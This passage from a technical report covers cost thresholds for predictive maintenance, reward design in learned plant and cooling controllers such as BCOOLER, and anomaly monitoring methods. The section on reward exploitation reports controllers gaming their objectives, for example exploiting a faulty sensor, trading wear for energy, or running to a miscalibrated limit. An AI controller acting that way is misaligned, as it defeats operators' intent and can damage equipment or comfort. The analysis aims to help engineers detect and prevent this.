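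*SCANIA Component X Dataset* (2024) describes real vehicle data that the truck maker Scania published with a cost table written by its own experts. An unnecessary workshop check costs between 7 and 10 units, and missing an approaching failure altogether costs between 200 and 500, depending on its urgency. For a truck that is either healthy or in the most urgent class, a check has a lower expected cost than no check when the probability of the urgent class is above 10 / (10 + 500), or about 2%. Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X*, report a lower total cost on these data than earlier methods achieved. Because this result comes from recorded data, it does not show that a fleet saved money.

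The right threshold is sometimes high. *Cost-Sensitive Learning for Predictive Maintenance* (2018) presents a business case with realistic but artificial costs, in which each correctly predicted outage saves $44 and each false alarm costs $55. A visit therefore saves money on average only when the probability of failure is above 55 / (44 + 55), or about 56%. Most of the expense is in sending a technician, since leaving a device broken for a few hours costs little.

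The formula needs adjusting when repairs are imperfect. If a repair prevents only half of the failures, the threshold in the first example doubles to 10%. The formula also assumes that the planner must either repair the machine now or never repair it, but a planner can often wait a week and check the readings again. This option makes waiting more attractive if the next readings will be informative and the machine is unlikely to fail in the meantime.

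The probabilities must also be accurate. In the previous section's example, selective repairs led a retrained model to estimate an 8% risk for pumps whose true risk was 80%. A 5% threshold would still flag those pumps, but a 50% threshold would miss them. Many models do not produce a probability at all. Jamshidi and colleagues write that most prognostic work predicts remaining useful life and that only a few studies estimate the chance of running without failure for a given period. A predicted life of 60 days cannot be compared with a 5% threshold unless the model also estimates how far off that prediction might be.

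### Targets that favour waiting

A plant may judge its maintenance team, or the software that advises the team, by things that are easy to count. The examples below are hypothetical and use invented numbers.

Suppose managers ask for fewer alarms. In the 1,000-machine example, raising the threshold from 5% to 50% immediately cuts alarms from 100 to 20. The 16 additional failures occur over the next three months, so the change may be reported as a success before they appear. A target for fewer work orders has the same weakness, because orders fall both when machines are healthier and when planners postpone repairs.

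Judging maintenance by short-term uptime can favour deferring repairs, even when the uptime figures include every failure. Suppose a planned repair stops a machine for 8 hours and a failure stops it for 80. Without a repair, the chance of failure is 3% in the first month, 6% in the second and 9% in the third. After a repair or a failure, the machine is as good as new, and its risk of failure for the rest of the quarter is negligible.

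| Month | Expected downtime that month if the team waits | Downtime if it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 hours | 8 hours |
| 2 | 4.8 hours | 8 hours |
| 3 | 7.2 hours | 8 hours |

Each row is for a machine that has not yet failed. A team judged on each month's uptime would defer the repair three times. Allowing for the chance of an earlier failure, waiting causes an average of 13.6 hours of downtime over the quarter, compared with 8 for a repair at the start. The machine will probably still need the repair at the end of the quarter.

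A longer measuring period reduces this problem but makes the target less useful for managing a team from month to month. Managers can instead keep the monthly figure and report the number of overdue repairs next to it. That number rises as soon as a team starts deferring repairs, long before failures increase. However, a team could keep it down by setting later due dates.

### Maintenance policies learned in simulation

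In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulated plant and adjusts its policy, the rule for choosing actions, to increase a numerical reward. Engineers write that reward, so they can build any of the targets above into it.

*Planning or Learning* (2026) notes that the failure caused by putting off maintenance may come hundreds or thousands of steps later, which makes it hard for the program to link the two. Many programs also discount the future, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a failure that costs 100,000 and comes 500 steps later counts as only about 660, so a 5,000 repair that would certainly prevent it does not seem worth the money. With γ at 0.999, the same failure counts as about 60,600 and the repair is worth it. The paper calls this a mismatch between discount and horizon, and points out that optimising the long-run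 average cost avoids it.

The reward can also include judgements that nobody has checked against a plant's actual costs. *Sequential Multi-objective Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) gives a small reward for replacing a part too early, a larger one for replacing it within a preferred window, and a penalty for replacing it late. The late penalty is c₃ × t + c₀, where t is the part's age in cycles, while an outright failure has a fixed penalty of c₄. The paper requires c₄ to be much larger than c₃, but this does not guarantee that failure gets the largest penalty. With invented values of 1 for c₃, 10 for c₀ and 100 for c₄, the penalty is 210 for a late replacement at cycle 200 and 100 for a failure. A program trained on those values would score better by letting an old part break than by replacing it late. This follows from the formula, but the paper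 does not report that its policy behaves this way.

Whether a goal is written as a cost or a reward can affect which policies look good. *Dynamic Repair and Maintenance of Heterogeneous Machines Dispersed on a Network* (2026) tested simple repair rules both ways. The rules seemed to come closest to the optimum for minimising cost when cost rose in proportion to wear, but this pattern disappeared when the goal was to maximise reward.

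*Planning or Learning* evaluates two simple ways to stop a program from trading reliability for something else: reward shaping, which enlarges the penalties during training, and action masking, which removes forbidden actions from the program's choices. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of simulated test problems, instead counts overdue compressor maintenance as a separate constraint cost, so that a program cannot simply offset it with better production. Maintenance counts as overdue once the time since the last maintenance exceeds the compressor's mean time to failure. This limit is lenient because many compressors would fail before reaching it.

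### Choosing load and repair together

In the examples so far, a machine wears at a fixed rate. In practice, operators can often slow wear by running the machine at a lower load, but this reduces output. The best load and the best time to repair then depend on each other.

In *Partially Observable Markov Decision Process Framework for Operating Condition Optimization*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) use one method to decide both how to run a machine and when to repair it. A partially observable Markov decision process is a model for making a series of decisions when the true state is hidden. Their machine has five levels of wear, from new (state 1) to nearly failed (state 5), plus a failed state. Vibration readings give only uncertain evidence of the current level. At the start of each production cycle, the method chooses one of three operating settings or a preventive repair.

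The method first learns, from past runs, how likely the machine is to move to a worse state at each setting and which readings are typical of each state. It then keeps a belief b, a probability for each state. After action a and new reading o, it updates the belief by

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) × Σₛ X(s′ | s, a) × b(s).

The sum gives the chance that the machine is now in state s′, based on the earlier belief about its state and the wear expected under action a. Z is the chance of seeing the reading o in that state. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

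The value of a belief is the best total reward the plant can expect from it:

V(b) = maxₐ [R(b, a) + γ × Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) × V(b′)].

R is the expected reward in the current cycle, and the second term is the discounted value of later cycles. Running the machine at a heavier load can therefore increase the current reward but reduce the total value if it wears the machine too quickly.

The rewards were 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5 per cycle for the three settings, −6 for a preventive repair and −25 for a failure. The resulting policy ran the machine at the lowest setting while it was healthy, switched to the highest once it was worn, and repaired it shortly before failure. In 500 simulations of 50,000 cycles each, it earned an average of 14,617, compared with 11,127 for always using the lowest setting and −9,213 for always using the highest.

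The size of the gain is hard to interpret because the competing policies kept the load at one setting and, from the description, seem to have made repairs only after failures. If so, much of the gain may come from preventive repair rather than from changing the load.

The recommendation to run a worn machine harder is also surprising. It follows from the learned probabilities, which give a machine in state 5 an 89% chance of failing in the next cycle at the lowest setting but only 28% at the highest. The data came from laboratory bearings, and the slowest tests also applied the most force, 12 kilonewtons compared with 10 in the fastest. The data therefore cannot separate the effects of speed and force, and a plant should not take the recommendation as a general rule. A second test, on NASA's simulated engines, had only one operating condition, so it tested the timing of repairs but not the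 choice of load.

The policy also depends on the costs, which Xu and colleagues assumed and did not vary, though they varied the number of wear states and other model parameters. In one of their sample cases, the method estimated a 36% chance that the machine was in wear state 3, 26% for state 4, 32% for state 5 and 7% for failure, and it kept the machine at the highest setting. The chance of a new failure in the next cycle was about 9%. With a failure costing about four times as much as a repair, the simple threshold for repair is 24%, so carrying on is reasonable. If a failure cost 20 times as much as a repair, the threshold would be 5% and the same decision would look reckless.

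To use such a method, a plant needs to know what an hour of output is worth at each load, what a planned repair costs including lost production, and what a failure costs including damage to other equipment. It also needs to know whether these figures change, for example when a spare part is out of stock or demand is low. The method assumes that every repair takes one cycle, costs the same at any level of wear and makes the machine as good as new. Injuries and releases of hazardous material are hard to price, so a plant may prefer to set limits on them that no amount of output can offset.

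The cost of a failure is usually the least certain of these figures, because a well-maintained plant has few failures to estimate it from. Engineers can check whether the uncertainty matters by repeating the calculation across a plausible range of costs. If a repair costs 5,000 and a failure costs between 50,000 and 200,000, the threshold lies between 2.5% and 10%. In the 1,000-machine example, no machine has a risk in that range, so the plant would repair the same 100 machines at any of those failure costs.

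## How supervisory control comes to optimise the wrong quantity

A learned supervisory controller chooses settings for a whole plant every few minutes, whereas a planner might weigh the cost of repairing a particular machine a few times a year. The controller accounts only for the costs that engineers wrote into its objective. It is also more exposed than the planner to errors in its model and sensors, because a search for the settings with the lowest predicted cost tends to find settings whose predicted cost is too low.

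### Inside a learned cooling controller

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* describes a system that DeepMind and Google built with Trane, a supplier of building controls, to run chiller plants, which make cold water for air conditioning. Chillers are refrigeration machines that move heat from the building's water into a second water loop, and cooling towers then release the heat outdoors. Normally, a rule-based program decides which machines run and at what setpoints. The learned program, BCOOLER, made those decisions instead, and the lower-level controllers tracked the setpoints as before.

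Every five minutes, BCOOLER went through these steps:

1. It read 50 measurements, including temperatures, flows and which machines were running.
2. It generated up to 100,000 candidate actions that satisfied 59 fixed limits. Each action was a set of 12 values, such as the water temperature for each chiller and the number of pumps and cooling towers to run.
3. Ten neural networks predicted each candidate's energy use over the next 15 minutes. They also predicted the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained measurements would reach.
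4. It discarded the candidates that the networks predicted would break a constraint.
5. It usually chose the remaining candidate with the best energy score.

The reward for each five-minute step was the negative of the plant's energy use, so the highest reward meant the lowest consumption. For a measurement with an upper limit u, a candidate passed the filter if

μ_c + α × σ_c ≤ u,

and among those that passed, BCOOLER chose the one with the lowest

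μ_E + α × σ_E.

Here μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the ten networks' predictions for the constrained measurement, μ_E and σ_E are the same quantities for energy, and α was 1. An action the networks disagreed about needed a wider predicted margin and a larger predicted saving to be chosen.

In 5% of decisions, or about 14 a day, BCOOLER instead favoured promising actions on which the networks disagreed. This gave it data about actions it had rarely tried. The constraint filter still applied. Engineers retrained the networks every day, although each day added only about 300 examples.

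### Two trials in working buildings

The first trial took place at a university, where one chiller plant cooled several buildings. The second was in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based program controlled each plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers excluded data from the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

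BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than Trane's rules at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned its rules before the trials, so the saving over an untuned plant might be larger. But both trials ran between the warm and cool seasons, and BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and at high loads, when the equipment was near full capacity and BCOOLER had fewer choices. The averages may not hold for a whole year.

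Some of the savings came from running colder water between the chillers and the cooling towers. The towers used more power to cool it, but the chillers' power use fell by more. BCOOLER broke the constraints about as often as the rule-based program did, partly because some limits were too tight for either to meet.

The savings grew during the experiment shown in the paper. BCOOLER may have improved as it collected data, but engineers also fixed software during the trial, and autumn weather made larger savings possible.

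These are good field results for energy. Alternating the programs daily gives a much fairer comparison than setting one year against the next, because both programs ran in similar weather on the same machines. But it also makes any difference in wear almost impossible to detect, because damage done on BCOOLER's days stays in the machines on the other days.

### What made the system hard to run

The old rules had kept many settings constant, so the historical data contained little evidence of what those settings did. The networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and load, and often ignored the actions. Their average error was low, but they were useless for comparing actions. The engineers found the problem by changing one action at a time and checking the predicted effect. For example, running one chiller instead of two at low load should reduce energy use.

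They fixed it partly by cutting the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50, accepting a higher average error in some cases. They also stopped training on data from the rule-based program, although there was about ten times as much of it. They still had no simulator for testing new versions.

Writing the constraints was difficult too. Facility managers could easily recognise a violation but had never had to list every constraint in advance. Some limits conflicted, so no candidate action satisfied them all. Others stopped BCOOLER from taking actions that were routine under the old rules.

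The plant also changed during the trials. Heat exchangers fouled and recovered after cleaning, sensor readings drifted, then jumped when technicians recalibrated the sensors, and engineers modified the software that passed commands to the equipment. Some sensors stuck or gave impossible values, and some used different units from the constraints. With so much changing, the researchers could not run two versions side by side for long enough to compare them, so the paper gives reasons for each fix but does not measure how much it helped.

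The engineers had to handle actions with slow effects separately. To avoid wear, a chiller could turn on and off at most once every two hours, so switching one off required a two-hour forecast of the load. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so hand-written rules chose the number of chillers. The engineers did not give BCOOLER control over the order in which chillers started, because that order took weeks to balance.

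### What has been deployed since

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* classifies the BCOOLER trials as two live experiments, not a broad rollout. It does not count the cooling of Google's own data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. The BCOOLER paper says its core algorithm is similar to the one used in those data centres, but gives few details. Google's widely cited 40% cut in cooling energy came from an earlier system that used neural networks to make recommendations. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted the claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility. It also cites a later production data centre where a controller trained on past records saved 14–21%.

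The largest industrial claim comes from a vendor, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025), which announced that several learned programs were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Engineers trained the programs in a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. Yokogawa reported that the plant initially used 10–15% less steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% less power. It was still evaluating the installation, and did not explain in the announcement how it measured the baseline.

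A smaller test shows that energy savings can come with less comfort. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran two controllers for a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. Compared with a constant thermostat setting, the learned controller used 20.9% less heat-pump energy after adjusting for weather (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 38.3%). Model predictive control, which plans ahead using a model of the house, saved 18.1%. The learned controller also kept the house cooler and led to three reports of discomfort, while model predictive control kept comfort acceptable.

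The learned controller's objective included temperature to account for comfort, but some of the saving presumably came from keeping the house cooler, which takes less heat. The headline figures do not show how the two controllers would have compared at the same indoor temperature.

### Wear that the objective leaves out

BCOOLER's reward counted only energy use. Starting and stopping a machine wears its motor, bearings and electrical contacts, but an energy meter does not measure that wear.

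An energy objective can encourage switching when the load is near the point where the best number of machines changes. In the BCOOLER data, one chiller used less energy than two at a load of about 200 tons, and two used less than one at 800 tons (a ton of cooling is about 3.5 kW). If the load hovers around the point in between where both options use the same energy, the lower-energy option can change every few minutes.

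As an invented example, suppose that stopping one of two chillers saves 20 kWh an hour, electricity costs $0.10 per kWh, and each stop and restart causes $5 of wear. A 15-minute stop saves 5 kWh, worth $0.50. Twenty such stops a day save $10 of electricity and cause $100 of wear, so the controller's reward rises even though the plant loses $90 a day. A stop pays only if it lasts longer than two and a half hours.

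The two-hour rule would have prevented most of this loss. A stop of at least two hours saves at least $4, so the plant would lose at most $1 each time. BCOOLER's developers had evidently thought about chiller wear, but they left it out of the reward.

The learned part of BCOOLER still chose how many pumps and cooling towers to run. The paper does not report starts per machine or any other measure of wear, so whether the savings wore the equipment faster is unknown. A three-month trial would probably be too short to reveal extra wear in any case.

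### Choosing the lowest of 100,000 predictions

Even when the objective is right, choosing the best prediction introduces a bias. The predicted energy use of action a is

Ê(a) = E(a) + e(a),

where E(a) is the true energy use and e(a) is the prediction error. The action with the lowest Ê tends to have a low E, but it also tends to have a negative e. The errors can average zero over all the candidates and still be well below zero for the one the controller chooses.

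In the simplest case, every candidate would use 500 kW, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 kW.

| Candidates | Expected lowest error, in standard deviations | Predicted power of the chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 500 kW |
| 100 | −2.5 | 475 kW |
| 10,000 | −3.9 | 461 kW |
| 100,000 | −4.4 | 456 kW |

With 100,000 candidates, the controller predicts a saving of 44 kW that does not exist. The plant uses 500 kW whichever action it takes.

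Real actions differ in energy use, so some of the predicted saving is usually real. If the true values also follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 20 kW, the chosen action's predicted use is about 98 kW below the average candidate's. About 79 kW of that is real and 20 kW is error. A perfect model would have saved 88 kW. With a less accurate model, whose errors are as widely spread as the true values, the predicted saving rises to 124 kW while the real saving falls to 62 kW.

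The errors in a real controller are far from independent. All 100,000 candidates share the same 50 measurements, so a faulty reading may shift every prediction by about the same amount, which leaves their order unchanged. Neural networks also give similar predictions for similar actions, such as two that differ by half a degree in one setpoint. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the expected lowest error shrinks from 4.4 standard deviations to

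4.4 × √(1 − ρ).

When ρ is 0.9, this is 1.4 standard deviations, and the imaginary saving in the first example falls from 44 kW to 14 kW. Measuring the effect in BCOOLER would require comparing the predicted and actual energy use of its chosen actions, and the paper does not make that comparison.

Assuming normal errors of equal size is also a simplification. A model usually makes larger errors for actions it has rarely seen, so the search can end up favouring those actions. Daily retraining partly corrects this, because once BCOOLER has tried an action, the energy meter records how much energy it used. Retraining cannot correct for wear, because nobody measures it.

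The constraint filter has the same weakness. Suppose 10,000 candidates would raise the water to 1 °F above its limit, and the temperature predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 °F. About 230 of them would pass the filter. Warmer water takes less energy to produce, so these candidates would also tend to have good energy scores.

A model trained on closed-loop data can even learn cause and effect backwards. *From Data to Valves* describes valve controllers that were first trained in a simulator built from a building's records. In those records, valves were open when rooms were hot, because the existing controls had opened them. On some units, the simulator reproduced this correlation instead of the cooling effect of an open valve. Simulated energy use also fell as the valve opened on 26 of the 45 units checked. A controller that minimises energy use in such a simulator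 could learn to open valves to save energy. The developers found these faults before the controllers were used in a building.

### Running up to the safety limit

In the heat exchanger example, an optimiser whose objective includes only energy will raise the stream from 60 °C to the 65 °C limit, because the objective assigns no value to the five degrees of margin that previously absorbed errors.

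Now suppose the thermometer reads 2 °C low.

| Policy | Temperature on the screen | True temperature | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed setpoint | 60 °C | 62 °C | 3 °C |
| Optimiser that stays 2 °C below the limit | 63 °C | 65 °C | 0 °C |
| Optimiser that runs to the limit | 65 °C | 67 °C | −2 °C |

The sensor error is the same in all three rows. With the fixed setpoint, the error uses up part of the margin, but when the optimiser runs the process at the limit, the same error takes it two degrees over. To stay safe, engineers have to give the optimiser a limit reduced by the largest plausible sensor error and accept the lost savings.

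BCOOLER operated right at a limit in a similar way during the live trials. The chilled water was supposed to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C) at the sensor in the main supply pipe. Each chiller controlled its output using its own sensor, which in this case read 2 °F higher than the main one. At a setpoint of 45 °F, the main sensor therefore read 43 °F. BCOOLER learned that it could raise the setpoint to 47 °F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45 °F.

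The paper presents this as an improvement because BCOOLER had compensated for a miscalibrated sensor. That is correct if the main sensor was accurate, but the paper does not explain how the engineers determined which of the two sensors was wrong. If the main sensor was reading 2 °F low, the water was at 47 °F, above its limit. A chiller setpoint of 45 °F would have been safe in both cases.

The paper reports no harm from this. Slightly warm water in an air-conditioning system mainly affects comfort, but the same behaviour would matter much more in a reactor.

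Compensation can also cause trouble after a technician recalibrates both sensors to agree, because a setpoint of 47 °F then gives water at 47 °F. A controller that still relied on the old difference would exceed the limit until it learned the new one. Daily retraining might correct this slowly, because each day adds only one day of new data to weeks of old data. This is a hypothesis, as the paper describes no such incident.

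### Documented cases of reward exploitation

Researchers call it reward hacking when a program earns a high reward without achieving what its designers wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formally defines a reward function as hackable if optimising it can reduce the true reward. The chiller that saves $10 of electricity and causes $100 of wear would meet this definition. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish programs that meet a task's literal requirements from programs that break the intended constraints of their environment. Their 26 anecdotes come from across machine learning, and many involve games and simulated tasks.

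Faulty sensors have led to reward hacking in simulations much simpler than a plant. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) cites a program that, in a 10-by-10 grid navigation task, hacked its reward because of an incorrect sensor reading.

*From Data to Valves* describes a system closer to industrial control. The designers considered a bonus for using less energy than a target, but set it to zero because closing the valve would earn the bonus even as the room became uncomfortable. The paper labels this part of the design as proposed and simulated.

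| Case | Type of evidence | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| BCOOLER raises a chiller's setpoint to 47 °F, and the main sensor reads its 45 °F limit | Field | None |
| A learned controller saves energy in a house but keeps it cooler | Field | Three discomfort reports |
| A controller closes a valve to earn an energy bonus | Proposed and simulated | None, as the designers removed the bonus |
| A program exploits an incorrect sensor reading in a grid world | Simulation | None outside the simulation |
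| A controller saves energy by switching machines too often | Hypothesis | None |

Neither field case is clear reward hacking. BCOOLER stayed within its constraint as the engineers had defined it, and the house test did not establish whether the low temperature came from the objective, an inaccurate model or the controller's early learning. None of the works discussed here documents a learned controller exploiting its reward in a power grid or an industrial process plant. Plants may have little reason to publish such a case, and those that measure only energy might not notice it.

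### Limits on actions

Fixed limits are the most dependable defence because they do not rely on a prediction. BCOOLER could not select an action that broke any of its 59 action limits. In each five-minute cycle, the valve system lets a command move at most 10 percentage points from the last executed command, whatever the learned program recommends.

These limits protect only against problems that someone anticipated. An upper limit of 45 °F on the chiller's own setpoint would have prevented the move to 47 °F, for example. It would also have wasted energy if the main sensor had been accurate, so engineers have to decide how much energy they are willing to waste to guard against a sensor error they cannot rule out.

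Some plants enforce limits in a separate layer that corrects the learned program's commands before they reach the equipment. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes an energy-storage system with such a layer. The layer kept the system within its constraints but gave the program too little feedback during training, so the designers added penalties to the reward. The penalties improved the program's choices but did not replace the layer.

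If a correcting layer changes the program's command but the records keep the original, the model can also learn to associate the original command with results the changed one produced. The valve system avoids this by recording the command the equipment carried out.

### Penalties for uncertainty

BCOOLER's penalty for disagreement between the networks makes it less likely to choose an action just because they happened to underestimate its power use. Suppose the networks predict an average of 470 kW for action A, with a standard deviation of 25 kW, and 480 kW for action B, with a standard deviation of 5 kW. BCOOLER adds the standard deviation to the average, which gives A a score of 495 and B a score of 485, so it chooses B even though A has the lower average.

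The penalty also makes the constraint filter stricter. In the example with 10,000 candidates that would break the temperature limit, an extra margin of one standard deviation cuts the number that look safe from about 230 to about 13. This assumes the networks' disagreement is as large as their real errors.

The ten networks' predictions often agree even when they are wrong, because the networks have the same design and learn from the same data. They differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they receive the examples. If a flow meter has drifted, all ten learn from the drifted readings. If no record includes a badly fouled condenser, all ten may underestimate the energy use of one by about the same amount, such as 40 kW. The standard deviation of their predictions would then be near zero, and so would the penalty.

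The penalty also fails to account for a biased thermometer, but for a different reason. The networks predict what the sensor will read, so their predictions can be perfectly accurate while the true temperature is two degrees higher than the reading. Using networks of different designs would reveal some shared modelling errors, but not the thermometer's bias.

### Putting wear in the objective

Engineers can add a cost for each start or movement to the objective:

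cost = energy cost + w × number of starts.

With w at $5, the controller would no longer make the 15-minute stops in the chiller example. But if it predicts only 15 minutes ahead, as BCOOLER's networks did, it would never stop a chiller, because it would compare $5 of wear with $0.50 of savings even if the chiller could stay off for ten hours and save $20. The controller needs a forecast that covers the full duration of the action's effects, or a separate rule for slow decisions, as BCOOLER had.

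The right value of w is also hard to find. A manufacturer may rate a motor for a certain number of starts, but the wear from each one depends on temperature, load and the time since the last start. If w is too low, the controller switches too often, and if it is too high, the plant wastes energy. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes the sensitivity of learned cooling control to reward design as a documented but unresolved problem.

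Penalising valve movement during training does not guarantee smooth control afterwards. The reward in *From Data to Valves* includes such a penalty, but in shadow mode the program's recommendations for fan-coil units, which cool individual rooms, still swung between extremes. The program had not been trained on units with those sensors.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends logging real measures of the task separately from the reward. For a chiller plant, these could include starts per machine and hours spent within a degree of a limit. An increase in either would show that saving energy may have made something else worse, even if nobody knows the right value of w.

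### Falling back to the old rules

In the BCOOLER trials, the rule-based program took back control if no candidate action passed the filters or if a constraint violation exceeded a set tolerance. DeepMind and Trane could also switch BCOOLER off whenever they disliked its recommendations, and only a person at Trane could switch it back on.

Fallback works well for visible failures, such as missing data or conflicting constraints. It also returns the plant to fixed setpoints, which usually leave more margin for sensor errors. But in BCOOLER, extra wear that broke no constraint would not have triggered fallback automatically.

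A drifted sensor can also stop the trigger from handing control to the rules. When the exchanger's optimiser holds the stream at a true 67 °C, the faulty thermometer reads 65 °C, which is within the limit, so the rules do not take over. A separate high-temperature trip with its own accurate thermometer would act at 65 °C, before the stream reached 67 °C.

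## Why anomaly monitoring misses slow and hidden failures

An anomaly detector does not need past examples of a fault, so it could in principle catch every fault described so far. It usually responds quickly to a sudden fault, such as a broken wire or a tripped pump. But a slow fault can stay below its threshold for months, and some faults never reach the threshold because the data the detector receives still look normal.

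### Fixed limits and control charts

The simplest monitor is a fixed limit, such as an alarm set at 90 °C on the exchanger's inlet thermometer when the stream normally arrives at about 80 °C. The alarm costs almost nothing and is rarely false, but if the thermometer drifts upward by 0.1 °C a week, its reading takes almost two years to reach the limit.

Engineers can set tighter limits from past data. In *AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps*, Alghtus, Gannan and colleagues (2025) compared fixed engineering limits with limits at the 95th percentile of past readings on a large pump at a petrochemical plant in the Gulf region. The fixed limits flagged nothing, while the percentile limits flagged between 35 and 37 readings on each of five sensors. But a 95th-percentile limit flags 5% of the data it came from whether or not the pump is healthy, so the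 flags alone are not evidence of early warning. The limits also flag only high readings, so they can miss a worn pump, which tends to deliver less flow and pressure. A random forest then classified the readings with 100% accuracy, but its labels came from the same percentile limits, so it had only learned to reproduce them.

A control chart bases its limits on the normal scatter of the readings. It converts each reading x to

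z = (x − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation in healthy operation, and raises an alarm if z is above 3 or below −3. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) applies such three-sigma limits to every sensor in the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. If the readings follow a normal distribution, one healthy reading in 370 falls outside the limits. The chart considers each reading alone, so twenty slightly high readings in a row count for no more than one.

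### Cumulative sums

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations that point the same way. It keeps two running totals:

C⁺ₜ = max(0, C⁺ₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k),

C⁻ₜ = max(0, C⁻ₜ₋₁ − zₜ − k).

The first total grows when readings are high and the second when they are low. Subtracting the allowance k at every step keeps ordinary noise from building up. The alarm goes off when either total exceeds h. With k = 0.25 and h = 8, healthy readings cause a false alarm after 370 samples on average, the same as with the three-sigma chart.

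If the readings suddenly shift up by one standard deviation and stay there, the first total grows by about 0.75 a day and passes 8 after about 11 days. The three-sigma chart takes 44 days on average, because each reading has about a 2.3% chance of crossing the limit. That chart is faster for a jump of three standard deviations, with an even chance of an alarm on the first day, so many plants would benefit from running both.

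### One slow drift, three monitors

Suppose the inlet thermometer's daily average normally has a standard deviation of 0.7 °C. A drift of 0.1 °C a week is then about 0.02 standard deviations a day. The calculation assumes one reading a day, independent Gaussian noise with a known mean and standard deviation, and a CUSUM that starts at zero on the day the drift begins.

The third monitor in the table uses a moving baseline. It subtracts the average of the previous 30 readings from each new one and plots the difference on a three-sigma chart.

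| Monitor | Average time between false alarms | Median delay | Error by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma chart | 370 days | 59 days | 0.8 °C |
| CUSUM (k = 0.25, h = 8) | 370 days | about 34 days | 0.5 °C |
| Three-sigma chart, 30-day moving baseline | 370 days | about 180 days | 2.5 °C |

On a three-sigma chart, noise pushes an occasional reading over the limit well before the drift itself reaches three standard deviations, which would take 150 days. By day 59 the drift is only 1.2 standard deviations, but the chance that at least one reading has crossed the limit is just over 50%.

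The drift alone would bring the CUSUM total to 8 on day 41. Noise usually triggers the alarm earlier because the total cannot fall below zero, which limits how much low readings can offset high ones. The median time to alarm is about 34 days, based on a numerical approximation.

With the moving baseline, the average of the previous 30 readings lags 15.5 days behind the newest one, so the difference settles at 15.5 × 0.02 = 0.31 standard deviations, however far the thermometer drifts. The chart raises an alarm about once in 250 days instead of once in 370. After a year the thermometer is wrong by more than 5 °C, but an engineer could not tell this from the alarms, because the plant has had about one and a half and a healthy thermometer would have produced one.

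A moving baseline is useful for faults that develop faster than it updates, such as the overheating in the ship motors. Some methods without an explicit baseline have the same weakness. For example, a neural network that forecasts the next reading from the last few receives the drifted readings as inputs, so its forecast can drift with them.

In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) measured such missed failures on data from a real sodium test loop. A detector that scored how fast each reading was changing ranked altered samples no better than chance when Blakely shifted readings by a constant amount. It did worse than chance on sensors pinned to a fixed value, because a stuck sensor's readings change less than a healthy one's. Detectors that used the level of the readings found the stuck sensors easily.

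The weakest part of the example is its assumption that daily readings are independent. Plant readings often resemble those of the day before. If the correlation between successive days is 0.8, sums over long periods have about three times the standard deviation they would have with independent readings, and a CUSUM with h at 8 gives far more false alarms. Engineers then have to raise h or model the correlation, which also changes the detection delay.

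### T² and Q

A chart for each sensor misses faults that show only in how the sensors vary together. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the main directions in which they vary together in healthy data. With z now a row of standardised readings, P the matrix of the directions kept, and Λ the diagonal matrix of their variances, two statistics summarise each set of readings:

t = zP,

T² = t Λ⁻¹ tᵀ,

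Q = ‖z − tPᵀ‖².

T² measures how far the readings have moved along the usual directions, and Q how far they have moved off them.

For example, the exchanger's valve opens further when the stream arrives hotter. Suppose valve position and inlet temperature have a correlation of 0.8, and PCA keeps the direction in which they rise together. Then one healthy sample in 370 has a T² above 9, and one in 370 has a Q above 1.8.

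| Valve position (z) | Inlet temperature (z) | T² | Q | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | 4.4 | 0 | None |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 2.0 | Q |
| +5 | +5 | 27.8 | 0 | T² |

In the second row, the valve is open further than usual even though the stream is cooler, which could mean fouling. Both readings are well within their three-sigma limits. If fouling opens the valve while the inlet temperature stays average, Q crosses its limit once the valve opening is 1.9 standard deviations above normal, well before the opening reaches its own three-sigma limit.

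*OperAItor* (2026), a system in which AI agents respond to faults in a simulated chemical process, uses both statistics on 42 signals. These include controller outputs, so the monitor can detect compensation by the controllers as well as changes in the measurements. Its PCA model was fitted to 3,040 samples taken half a minute apart, or about 25 hours of simulated operation, which in a real plant would be too short to include seasonal changes or more than very little wear.

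T² also dilutes small faults when it combines many signals. If it covers 50 independent quantities, one of them has to move about 5.7 standard deviations for an even chance of an alarm on a given day, compared with 3 if it had its own chart. PCA finds only linear relationships. In *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025), PCA monitoring detected none of the faults simulated in a version of the Tennessee Eastman plant, while nonlinear methods did better. The paper attributes this to feedback loops making the relationships nonlinear.

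### Networks that reproduce the fault

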